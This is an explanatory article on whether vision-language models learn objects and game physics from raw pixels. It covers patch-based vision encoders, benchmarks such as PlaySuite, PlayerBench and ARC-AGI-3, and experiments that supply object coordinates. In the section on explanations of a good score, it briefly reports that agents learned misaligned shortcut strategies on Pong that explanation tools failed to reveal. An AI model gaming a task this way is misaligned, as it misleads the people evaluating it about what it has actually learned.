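# Do AI models learn physics and objects from pixels when they play unfamiliar games, and where in the network would that knowledge be?

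## What would it mean to learn a new game from pixels?

A video game is a program that keeps a record of its current state, draws a picture of that state on the screen, and changes the record when the player presses a key. The record includes where each object is, how fast it is moving, and how many lives remain. On the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, it fits into 128 bytes of memory, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) note in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. The player sees only the picture and has to infer the record from it.

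Researchers have long used games to test neural networks. The deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known early system, learned Atari games from screen images and the score, but its developers trained it from scratch on each game. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, learn from web pages, photographs and documents before anyone connects them to a game. Can such a model learn a game it has never played from raw pixels? Raw pixels are the colour values of the screen image, with no list of objects, coordinates or game variables.

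Learning a new game from pixels could mean learning to see its objects, infer its rules or play it well. A model can label every object on the screen correctly and still mispredict what happens when two of them touch. It can also make good moves out of habit, without having inferred the rules.

### From colour values to a key press

In Pong, two bats knock a ball back and forth. An Atari frame of the game is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 100,800 numbers, none of them labelled "ball". *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) is software that turns Atari frames into lists of objects. In its sample Pong frame, one bat is at (25, 76) and the other at (145, 91), each 4 by 15 pixels. The ball, at (76, 78), measures 2 by 4, so it covers eight of the frame's 33,600 pixels.

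A network does arithmetic on these numbers in successive stages called layers. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which ordinarily stay the same from frame to frame. The numbers each layer produces for a given frame are called activations. Any knowledge of Pong that a model has before the first rally is therefore in its weights, while information it computes about the current rally is in its activations or in notes stored by the harness. The harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions.

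Many current models begin with a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. With P = 16 and three colour channels, each patch is a row of 768 numbers. A trained matrix turns that row into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second vector that represents the patch's position in the sequence. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn even that one patch lies directly below another.

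Vision-language models then merge the patches into fewer tokens, the vectors that the language model processes as a sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives a count of 784 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL at the same image size. If a harness stretched the Pong frame to that size, the ball would measure about 11 by 17 pixels. A Gemma token covers 56 by 56 pixels, so the ball would fill about 6% of its area, compared with about 19% for a Qwen3-VL token. The numbers in the token's vector would have to encode the ball's exact position within that area.

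Each layer of the vision transformer does two things to the vectors:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_{\ell-1}$ is the set of vectors that enters layer $\ell$, and LN only rescales them. MSA is attention, the only step that moves information between patches. For each patch, an attention head (one of several parallel units) scores all the patches for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from each patch in proportion to its weight. This lets the patch with the lower half of the ball receive information from the patch with the upper half. The MLP is a small network that processes each patch's vector separately.

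The plus signs mean that each layer adds to what came before instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They worked on language models, but the additive structure is the same. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it, and what it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. This matters for finding where a network keeps its knowledge, because if the ball's position turns up in the stream at layer 20, layer 5 may have put it there.

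The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a merger that compresses each square of four patch vectors into one visual token for the language model. In the preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, image vectors occupy positions in the input just as word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL then processes all the tokens through 36 more layers, with 4,096 numbers per token and 32 attention heads in each layer, according to *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of its vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so visual information enters at more than one point.

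A vision-language model outputs a score for every possible next piece of text. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) describes a typical playing loop. The harness pauses the game, captures the screen and sends it to the model with the rules, the available actions and the last five steps. The model replies with one word, such as "left", and the harness presses the matching key. A DQN instead outputs one number per action, an estimate of the reward that will follow, and the player program takes the action with the highest number.

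### Objects, mechanics and the missing velocity

An object representation is internal activity that groups one thing's parts, position and properties and keeps them separate from those of other things. OCAtari's list does this outside the network, giving each object a category, position, size and colour. Delfosse and colleagues chose to count as objects only small elements that the player can interact with, so the walls in Pong are part of the background. This choice matters little in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it leaves out the maze, which constrains every move. A network need not contain such a list, and the numbers that represent the ball may be spread across several vectors and mixed with numbers that represent the bat.

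A mechanic is one rule of a game: a condition, and the change it causes when the condition holds. The formal version here comes from Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), who ask in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* how fast a network can learn such rules. They built a world model, a learned system that predicts how an environment will change given its state and an action, and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with undisclosed rules. Each mechanic $m$ has a condition $c_m$, either true or false of the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and a change $e_m$. It "fires" when the condition is true. All the mechanics that fire on a given turn together produce the next state:

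$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus \{\, e_m : c_m \text{ is true of } s_t \text{ and } a_t \,\}$$

which is to say the old state with all those changes applied, in the order the program lays down. Game physics is the subset of mechanics that governs motion and contact. It need not match the real world: a ball that never slows down and never falls would be wrong in a gymnasium and is perfectly right in a bat-and-ball game.

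Onoda and colleagues count a mechanic as learned only if the network can also predict the change where it has never seen it happen, whether at another spot on the board, to another object or on another level. They score only the parts of the picture that the mechanic changes, because in their games copying the previous frame already gets 98.8% of the picture right.

Suppose the ball can bounce off the top wall of a court, which is at y = 0 with heights counted downwards, and the player's bat is on the line x = 140. A player who sees only one frame, with the ball at (116, 8), can't tell whether it is rising towards the bat or returning to the opponent, and the right move depends on which it is. The previous frame shows the direction. If the ball was at (108, 14), it has moved 8 to the right and 6 up, so the player must get ready. If it was at (124, 14), it is moving away from the player.

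One step later, the approaching ball is at (124, 2), and without a wall it would go on to (132, −4). When the next height would be negative, the wall mechanic flips the signs of the height and the vertical speed. The ball therefore arrives at (132, 4), now falling at 6 per frame, and crosses the bat's line at (140, 10). To predict that crossing point, a system must find the ball in each frame, treat it as the same ball, subtract its positions to get its velocity, know where the wall is, apply the wall mechanic, and keep updating the position until the ball reaches the bat.

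Subtraction alone gives the wrong vertical speed just after the bounce. Between (124, 2) and (132, 4) the ball seems to fall by only 2, because it hit the wall and reversed direction between the two frames. A network that used this speed would send the bat to height 6 instead of 10. The bat would still return the ball, because it is 15 pixels tall and covers 10 even when placed as near to 6 as the wall allows. A third frame reveals the error, because the ball's vertical speed appears to change from 6 up to 2 down, which never happens in free flight in this game.

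The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to feed the network several frames at once. DQN received the last four. Among the 49 Atari games in the main DQN study, Hausknecht and Stone found none that still hid part of its state from a player given four frames. They also showed that memory can replace the extra frames. Their variant of DQN received one frame at a time but carried activations forward from one step to the next, and on nine Atari games it did roughly as well as DQN on average. It also coped with a version of Pong that blanked out half the screens at random.

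Some harnesses for vision-language models provide less than this. The standard prompt in *PlaySuite*, a benchmark of 5,734 independent games (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026), includes the current image and an optional text history. A model given this prompt can work out a ball's velocity only if the text records where the ball was.

### What "zero-shot" leaves in

From here on, zero-shot play means playing a game with no training and no example play on that game. Papers use the phrase more loosely, to cover four separate conditions.

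| Condition | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this game | Weights adjusted to its frames or its score | Training on similar games, or on text about this one |
| No example play | Copying somebody else's moves | Written rules and controls |
| No instructions | A ready-made goal, key list or rulebook | Guesses from the picture, the title or the genre |
| No learning during play | Use of what earlier moves revealed | Whatever the weights held at the start |

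PlaySuite's developers did not tune any model to its games. They supply each game's title, genre and any notes on the controls from the game's own developer, but no solution strategies. The playing loop described earlier also puts the rules in the prompt, so a good score under that loop is some evidence that a model can follow rules but little evidence that it can discover them.

Taken strictly, the last condition forbids learning the rules during play, which a newcomer has to do because the opening frame of a new game seldom reveals them. Before a mechanic had been triggered for the first time, the world model of Onoda and colleagues correctly predicted only 3.7% of the cells it affected. Freezing the weights does not enforce the condition, since a model can pick up a rule from the history in its prompt and use it on the next move. What a model learns while playing should therefore be counted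 separately.

The first condition is nearly impossible to check with famous games. The rules of Pong, its goal and advice on how to play it are all over the web. Qwen3-VL was pretrained on about a trillion tokens in each of its two main stages, including documents from Chinese and English websites and material on real and fictional entities. A model trained on this data may have learned from a sentence that the ball bounces off walls, even if it has never played Pong. If it then plays well, we can't tell from its score whether it inferred the rule from the screen or recalled it from training.

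Benchmark designers have tried to keep models from relying on what they already know about a game. *VideoGameBench* (2025) uses ten popular games from the 1990s and keeps three of them secret. Secrecy stops developers from tuning a model to those three, but the training text still includes material about them because they are popular. PlaySuite instead uses amateur and independent games that few people have written about. That is the better defence, although the games are public, so a model could have trained on them, and an obscure platform game still resembles well-known ones.

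### Nobody starts from nothing

Human players also bring a great deal of knowledge to a new game. In Breakout, the player uses a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The AI company Vicarious observed in *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) that someone seeing the game for the first time starts to interpret it within seconds from experience of the world. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps people play.

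The researchers built a browser game in which a small figure must fetch a key and reach a door, using platforms and ladders and avoiding spikes and a deadly pink enemy. They then made versions that changed the game's appearance, or in a few cases its handling, but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. For each version they recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, and nobody could play twice. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish fast, but nobody told them the goal.

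| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures (enemy as coin, ladder as fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
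| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| All these visual clues removed at once | about 20 | about 40 |
| Screen turned by 90 degrees | about 3 | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original |

Recognisable pictures helped people work out what to do and in what order. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 did when plain blocks replaced the pictures. The disguises that hurt performance most on their own were decoys, which made it hard to tell what was an object, and textures that stopped players from assuming that things that look alike behave alike. With every clue removed, people wandered almost at random, and many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the pay. Several said they could finish only by memorising the game.

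To check whether the disguised versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar disguises to a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. It did about equally well whether the disguise hid the meanings, the objects or the clues about what supports a player. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many interactions. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image and so build in the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things. The check is useful but imperfect, because it used a smaller game (the full one was too hard for the program) and averaged only the runs that succeeded.

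The table's apparent ranking of objects well above physics is shaky, because neither the turned screen nor the reversed keys introduced a law of motion that people had never met. Turning the screen keeps gravity steady and only points it sideways, and reversing the keys is a fixed swap that a player can work out in a few presses.

Prior knowledge can also lower a player's score. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

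Vision-language models also use prior knowledge of what objects look like. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) used one to pick out useful moments from a separate game-playing agent's experience, then changed only the pictures shown to the vision-language model. When keys were drawn as lava, or everything was covered in abstract patterns, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often, although its own view of the game had not changed. The vision-language model was judging the agent's experience rather than playing, but its judgements clearly depended on what keys and doors usually look like.

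### Three explanations of a good score

Suppose a vision-language model plays the bat-and-ball game for the first time and returns ten balls in a row. One explanation is that the screen resembles Pong and the model is following advice about Pong that it recalls from its training text.

A network may also learn a cue that happens to work, such as "keep the bat level with the ball". Following this rule requires no knowledge of velocity or walls, and it succeeds as long as the bat can keep up. Trained networks do learn such cues. Delfosse and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents learned misaligned strategies even on Pong, and the usual tools for explaining a network's decisions failed to reveal them. Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, trained a DQN on a version of Space Invaders until it averaged 510 points. When they partly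 randomised the enemies' positions, it averaged 280, about the same as pressing keys at random. The rules of the game had not changed, so whatever the network had learned depended on the enemies' usual positions.

The third explanation is that the system has a reusable model of objects and rules. It tracks the ball, represents how walls affect the ball's path, and calculates that the bat has to be at height 10. Theory-based agents write such a model as an explicit program. In an ordinary network, the model would have to exist in the network's activations. Researchers look for it there with probes (small classifiers trained to read a variable from the activations) and activation patching (copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match).

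Object knowledge also comes in degrees, and it can protect a learner against changes in appearance much more than against changes in layout. Jaiswal and Srivastava also built a simple learner that received a ready-made list of objects sorted into categories such as "moving and bad". It kept a perfect score on Space Invaders when they changed the colours, sizes or pictures, but dropped to 42% of the maximum when they moved the enemies.

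Changing a rule distinguishes the explanations better than changing how the game looks. Suppose the ball can pass through the top wall and come back in at the bottom of a court 160 pixels high. The ball that was heading for (132, −4) now appears at (132, 156) and crosses the bat's line at (140, 150). A player working from memories of Pong waits at height 10. A player that follows the ball moves too late, unless the bat is very fast. A player with a reusable model also misses the first time, because nothing on the screen indicated the new rule. After a few such balls, though, it should be waiting at the right height, even when the ball leaves at a new point.

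If a model's score drops when someone redraws a game, that is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems. Dubey's players certainly had a working notion of objects and rules, yet plain blocks alone more than doubled their time. The model may have memorized the original game, or it may have lost the same visual clues that people lose. How quickly it recovers is better evidence of which explanation is right than the drop itself.

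## How well do current models play unseen games from the screen alone?

Early results were poor. In 2024, Waytowich and colleagues tested general-purpose vision-language models on Atari games in Atari-GPT. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) reports that those models understood what was on the screen but struggled with exact positions and consistent control. *IPR-1* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with agents that had learned by trial and error on the same 200 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.34 when the aim was to reach the game's own goal, and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.37. An agent trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, averaged 0.53.

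Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better on some tests. Their scores are still hard to interpret unless we know what information the harness gave the model, whether the game paused while the model chose its next action, and whether the model could have had access to information about the game beforehand.

### Thousands of little-known games

PlaySuite (October 2026) is the broadest test. Varghese and colleagues ran fourteen open models, with 2 to 30 billion parameters, on 5,630 games from itch.io, a site where independent developers publish games, and 104 from PyWeek, a contest for games written in Python. The results therefore cover small open models, not the strongest commercial ones.

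When a game came with a title, genre and description but no listed controls, most models' prompts suggested common keys to try and gave general advice, such as clicking "Start" on a menu and switching to another key when nothing changes. The game paused while the model chose its action. On itch.io games, the model acted about once every three seconds of game time for five minutes, or roughly 100 times.

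The thousands of games don't share a scoring system, so a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, watched a video of each run and noted events such as a rising score or a new area. A fixed rule then converted those events into a level from 0 to 4. A run gets level 1 if the game visibly responds to the player's input twice, level 2 for a higher score or a new area, level 3 for both or for a completed objective, and level 4 only for a victory screen.

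A player who did something visible in every game but never scored a point would average 1. When the prompt included no earlier steps, Qwen3-Omni did best, averaging 0.84 on itch.io and 1.26 on PyWeek. It reached level 2 or higher in 19.5% of itch.io runs and 37.0% of PyWeek runs. When the prompt included the last three steps, the larger of two Gemma 4 models did best, averaging 1.02 on itch.io and 1.37 on PyWeek.

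Even a score of 2 is weak evidence that a model understood the game, because a counter can go up after blind clicking. The models did best in simulation games (0.89) and strategy games (0.86), where resources often accumulate on screen. They did worst in puzzles (0.61) and adventures (0.54), where progress more often depends on figuring out what to do. The published results include no score for random key presses, so it's hard to know how much understanding an average of 0.84 required.

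The judge seems adequate for comparing averages. Six people rated 60 of the videos, and the judge's rating was within one level of a human's in 90.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.0% between two humans. But one level is a wide margin when most scores are near the bottom of the scale, where it separates a model that only moved around from one that made progress.

Giving models a history of earlier steps lowered their scores on average, even though a single frame doesn't show velocity. On a sample of 200 itch.io games, the mean score fell from 0.616 without history to 0.544 with three earlier steps and 0.511 with ten. The effect varied widely between models. On the full itch.io set, the larger Gemma 4 improved from 0.71 to 1.02 with history, while Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 0.67 to 0.27. The history was text instead of earlier frames, and it contained the model's own mistakes. Varghese and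 colleagues list this kind of clutter among the common causes of failure.

Slow control explains only a small part of these models' shortfall. When the researchers let the models act three times per second on the PyWeek games instead of once every three seconds, the mean rose from 0.862 to 0.926.

### Strong models against first-time players

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested much stronger models in *Game2Player* (November 2026). They used coding agents to turn 568 free web games into test environments that read progress directly from the game's internal state, so no video judge is needed. They held out 50 of those games, with 287 tasks, as a benchmark called PlayerBench. The tasks include building four towers in a defence game and destroying forty bricks with a ball.

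The models got more help than in PlaySuite. The prompt explained the rules, controls and task, and the game paused at every decision. Each model had 100 steps and could see the current screenshot, six earlier ones and a text record of previous steps. Like other tests that supply the rules, this one provides little evidence about whether a model could have discovered them.

Fifteen people played the same tasks with the same instructions, each task for the first time. They had to play in real time, for up to ten minutes per attempt.

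| Player | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, the best open model | 45.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on other games | 31.2% | 15.0% |

The commercial models ran at low reasoning effort. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 62.0% progress and completed 41.1% of the tasks. The best models therefore get nearly as far as newcomers on average, but finish noticeably fewer tasks. The comparison is rough because people could not pause to think, while models were limited to 100 steps, which a person pressing keys for ten minutes would easily exceed.

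Some of the 50 games were also familiar, including chess, a memory-card game and Kingdom Rush, a popular tower-defence game. Jiang and colleagues kept the test games out of their own training data, but they had no control over whether other developers' models had trained on guides to Kingdom Rush. Familiarity clearly isn't enough, though. The best of four mid-range models made 92.8% progress on Kingdom Rush but only 9.8% on Celeste Classic 2, the sequel to a well-known platform game.

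Small score gaps between models are weak evidence of a difference in ability, because the harness also affects scores a lot. On GameWorld, a separate benchmark of 34 browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol made 64.3% progress with Jiang and colleagues' harness and 71.8% with GameWorld's own. With the same change of harness, GLM-5.3-Flash's progress fell from 48.6% to 34.5%. GameWorld's harness translates named game actions into fixed inputs, whereas Jiang and colleagues' harness requires the model to specify which keys to press and how long to hold them.

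### Pokémon from screenshots

The best-known success from pixels alone is in Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes a person many hours to finish. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 states that the model finished the game using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models needed a complex set of helper tools to play at all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites an independent stream in which GPT-5.6 Sol also beat FireRed with a vision-only harness.

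To finish FireRed, a model must read menus, recognise doors and keep track of its location over thousands of screens, which earlier models could not do unaided. The game is a much weaker test of physics because battles are turn-based, the game mostly waits for the player, and hardly anything depends on predicting where a moving object will be.

FireRed is also a poor example of an unseen game, because the web is full of guides to it. In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze repeated the Fable 5 run and found facts in the model's reasoning that had not appeared on the screen. In one case, described in a later post, *The Brave Wanderer*, the model wrote down "Oak's Parcel", the name of an item, 141 turns before the game first showed it. This is one person's replication, but it is hard to explain how the model knew the name so early unless it had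 memorised it. The blogger estimates that memorised walkthroughs accounted for half of the model's fluency.

OpenAI also mentions a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, so this is better evidence of play in a new game. But it is a single demonstration, the game has a famous predecessor, and its cards have their effects printed on them, so a player can read most of the rules on the screen.

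### Does practice on other games carry over?

If a model learned something general about how games work, training it on some games should help with others. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training two small Qwen3.5 models on 307 hours of recorded play, none of it from the 50 test games. The 9-billion-parameter model more than doubled its progress on PlayerBench (last two rows of the table). On GameWorld, which shares no games with the training collection, the same model went from 30.0% to 53.1%. The standard deviation of progress across four repeated evaluations was at most 2.5 points, so the gains are too large to be chance.

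It is less clear what carried over. The researchers froze the vision encoder, so it extracted the same information from a frame before and after training. The improvement must come from how the rest of the network used that information.

Some of the improvement was plainly skill with the controls. In a held-out platform game called *Give Up*, the length of a key press largely decides how far the character runs and jumps. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model specified a duration for 1% of its key presses and made 12.3% progress. After training, it specified one for 47% and made 92.5% progress. In the brick game, it went from destroying two bricks to 39, and it spent 29 of its steps waiting and watching the ball. Learning how long to hold a key helps in almost any action game, but it doesn't require learning the laws of a particular game.

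Zhang and colleagues had tried a more ambitious version of the same idea in 2025. Their system, IPR, combines the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a world model. The vision-language model proposes several short sequences of actions, the world model predicts the outcome and reward of each, and the system carries out the best one. The researchers trained IPR on progressively larger sets of games and tested it on 50 unseen games. Scores on the unseen games rose steadily with the number of training games, whether the aim was to survive, explore or reach the goal.

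This is good evidence that something transfers, but not that what transfers is physics. Most games in the collection are old console titles, which share many conventions and may be described in Qwen3-VL's training data. Zhang and colleagues argue for physics partly from PhysCode, a set of action codes they designed to group actions by physical effect instead of by key. They trained world models on all but ten games and measured how well the predicted image features matched the real ones in those ten. The match was 0.9798 with PhysCode and 0.9784 with ordinary key presses, where 1 is perfect, but the average absolute error was slightly higher with PhysCode. These differences are too small to support much of a claim about physical understanding.

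### Do the models fail at seeing, predicting or acting?

In one PlaySuite run of a game called Goob, the model Gemma 3 made two different kinds of mistake. It located a spike and a blue slime correctly but placed a coin on the wrong side of the screen. It also noted that the instructions specified the arrow keys, but kept pressing "d". The final score reflects both mistakes but doesn't distinguish between them.

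Baghel and Chopra separated them by giving models the positions of the objects. They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since overtaken, on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The prompt named the game and listed the possible actions, the game paused at every frame, and all three models would have known the games from text. There were four conditions:

- the image alone;
- the image plus a list of objects and coordinates that the model had itself extracted from that image in an earlier step;
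- the image plus correct coordinates, which the OCAtari software reads from the console's memory;
- the correct coordinates with no image.

The scores are averages over two runs of 600 frames. A Pong score is the points won minus the points lost.

| Game and model | Image only | Image + own coordinates | Image + correct coordinates | Correct coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Claude | −16 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
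| Pong, Gemini | −7 | −3 | −1 | −12 |
| Pong, GPT-4o | −5 | −6.5 | −3 | −14 |
| Breakout, Claude | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Breakout, Gemini | 7 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Breakout, GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, Claude | 80 | 150 | 175 | 90 |
| Space Invaders, Gemini | 95 | 80 | 170 | 95 |
| Space Invaders, GPT-4o | 130 | 65 | 185 | 105 |

Adding correct coordinates to the image raised the score in all nine cases. Each case had only two runs, so a difference of one or two points in Pong could be chance, but the consistent improvement is convincing evidence that these models scored lower because they didn't know precisely where things were.

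Giving Claude the coordinates it had listed itself helped it almost as much as giving it the correct ones, even though its own coordinates contained no information that wasn't already in the image. Claude could find the ball and the bat when asked to list them, but it failed to use what it could see when asked to choose a move directly. The information was available to the network but didn't affect its choice of move until Claude had written it down, so neither blindness alone nor bad control explains the failure.

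Writing down coordinates was risky for Gemini and GPT-4o because the coordinates were often wrong. Baghel and Chopra measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of real objects that a model finds with the share of its reported objects that are real, and is 1 when perfect. On 100 deliberately difficult frames per game, Claude scored 0.715, Gemini 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. In Space Invaders, which has 20 to 50 objects on screen, Gemini and GPT-4o played worse with their own lists of coordinates than without them.

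The researchers conclude that coordinates help only when a model extracts them accurately. Gemini is a partial exception, because its object lists were inaccurate but it still scored better with them in Pong and Breakout. A likely reason is that F1 counts every object equally, while a Pong player needs little more than the ball and two bats, so a model can miss most of the objects in a test set and still find the ones that matter for its next move.

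Claude was much more accurate when the game frames were enlarged. Its F1 score averaged 0.31 over the three games at the Atari's native 160 by 210 pixels, and 0.68 at 1280 by 720. Enlarging a frame adds no information about the game, but if Claude divides images into patches, as the vision transformers described earlier do, a ball that occupied a small corner of one patch now fills one or more patches. A harness that sends small screenshots can therefore make a model look much worse at seeing objects than it is.

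Baghel and Chopra also tested how accurate the coordinates need to be. They shifted correct coordinates by random amounts and ran each setting ten times for 300 frames. At the lowest noise level, the typical shift was a tenth of the frame. On the original Atari screen, that is about 16 pixels horizontally (the width of the bat in Breakout) and 21 vertically (more than the height of the bat in Pong). Claude's Breakout score fell 14%, from 5.0 to 4.3, and GPT-4o's fell 20%, from 5.0 to 4.0. Both drops are smaller than the 30–40% reported in the paper's text. With four times as much noise, Claude scored 2.8 and GPT-4o scored 2.6.

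In Pong, Claude's score dropped from −0.6 to −2.2 at the lowest noise level and stayed there as the researchers added more noise. Once an error is bigger than the bat, increasing it seems to do no further harm. Space Invaders showed no clear pattern, probably because a random shot into a dense block of aliens often hits one.

Baghel and Chopra argue that perfect coordinates did so badly without the image because the image supplies the context that makes them meaningful. Coordinates give the ball's exact position, but the image shows what kind of scene it is, where the edges are and which objects matter. With both, the model can use the image to decide which coordinates to compare, and then compare them precisely.

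That is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the image. The coordinates-only prompt used the original screen scale instead of the enlarged one, and it told the model to use the ball's velocity without providing any velocities. But it also identified the bat and gave the rule of moving right when the ball is to the right. It is therefore hard to attribute Claude's score of zero in Breakout to missing information alone, and a confusing prompt may have contributed.

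The image wasn't always necessary, either. In a scenario from the 3D shooter VizDoom, the player stands still, turns and fires at approaching enemies. Claude made 5 kills from the image alone, 12 from correct coordinates alone and 14 with both. GPT-4o did better with the image, making 12 kills from it and only 3 from coordinates. Whether coordinates alone are enough seems to depend on the model and on how much of the scene it must understand to choose a move.

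None of this measures prediction, because every decision in the experiment relied on a single frame with no memory of earlier ones. No model could calculate a ball's speed. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring it, because they trained the same vision-language model with and without their world model's predictions. Adding the predictions raised the exploration score from 1.78 to 2.77 and the goal-reaching score from 1.22 to 1.34, but lowered the survival score from 0.95 to 0.76. If the world model had mainly helped the player predict physical events, one would expect survival to improve, since staying alive means anticipating what is about to hit you.

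Acting and predicting are hard to separate. Jiang and colleagues' coding agents wrote programs to play 43 of the 50 PlayerBench games. The programs read the positions of visible objects from the game and acted in real time. Their lead over the best of four mid-range vision-language models was largest in racing games, at 100.0% progress against 18.2%, and in rhythm games, at 80.0% against 33.1%. The programs had several advantages, including repeated revision on the same games they played, but timing matters most in these two genres. In a paused game, a vision-language model has to decide in advance how long to hold a key, and the right duration depends on how far the car will travel in that time, so apparently clumsy control may be a failure to predict.

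Physics puzzles test prediction more directly. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* (2026) compares people and models on 28 levels of a game designed to test physical problem-solving in people, with the same number of attempts for each. People passed 61% of the levels on average within four attempts. The best model without access to the game's state in code solved 9 levels (32%). Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 (82%) when it received the state as structured text.

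The text may have included properties that the picture didn't show, so the model may have had more information when it worked from text. Even so, a model that solves 23 levels from a description must be able to predict much of what objects will do. For Gemini 3 Pro at least, the main obstacle in these puzzles was extracting an accurate description of the scene from the pixels.

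## Can models work out a game's rules when the screen is given as text?

When a prompt lists a red block at (12, 4), a model doesn't have to find the block in an image or estimate its position. If it still plays badly, the problem must be in how it infers the rules, plans or acts. Researchers who want to study rule inference on its own therefore often replace the screen with text. Gemini 3 Pro also received the state of the physics puzzles as text.

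Playing well from text is not evidence that a model learns from pixels, because the harness has already turned the picture into symbols and the text bypasses a vision-language model's image encoder.

Text formats differ in how much perception they leave to the model. A grid of numbers gives the exact colour of every cell, but the model must still work out which cells form an object and what that object is for. A ready-made list of objects and positions also removes the need to group cells, so it is a purer test of rule inference. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares several ways of presenting number grids, scoring each against an answer key that the researchers wrote in advance. Text that stated every cell scored 3 out of 28. Text that included a guess at each object's role in the game, with evidence, scored 20, and adding computed relations between objects raised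 that to 25.

### Hidden rules on a 64 by 64 grid

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Onoda and colleagues tested their world model, uses a grid of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public, in which nothing changes until the player acts. Each frame has 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell.

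The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as persistent objects, symmetry, gravity, bouncing, and agents that pursue goals. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels build on it.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

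The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the model completes level $\ell$ in $a_\ell$ actions and the human baseline is $h_\ell$, the level score is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

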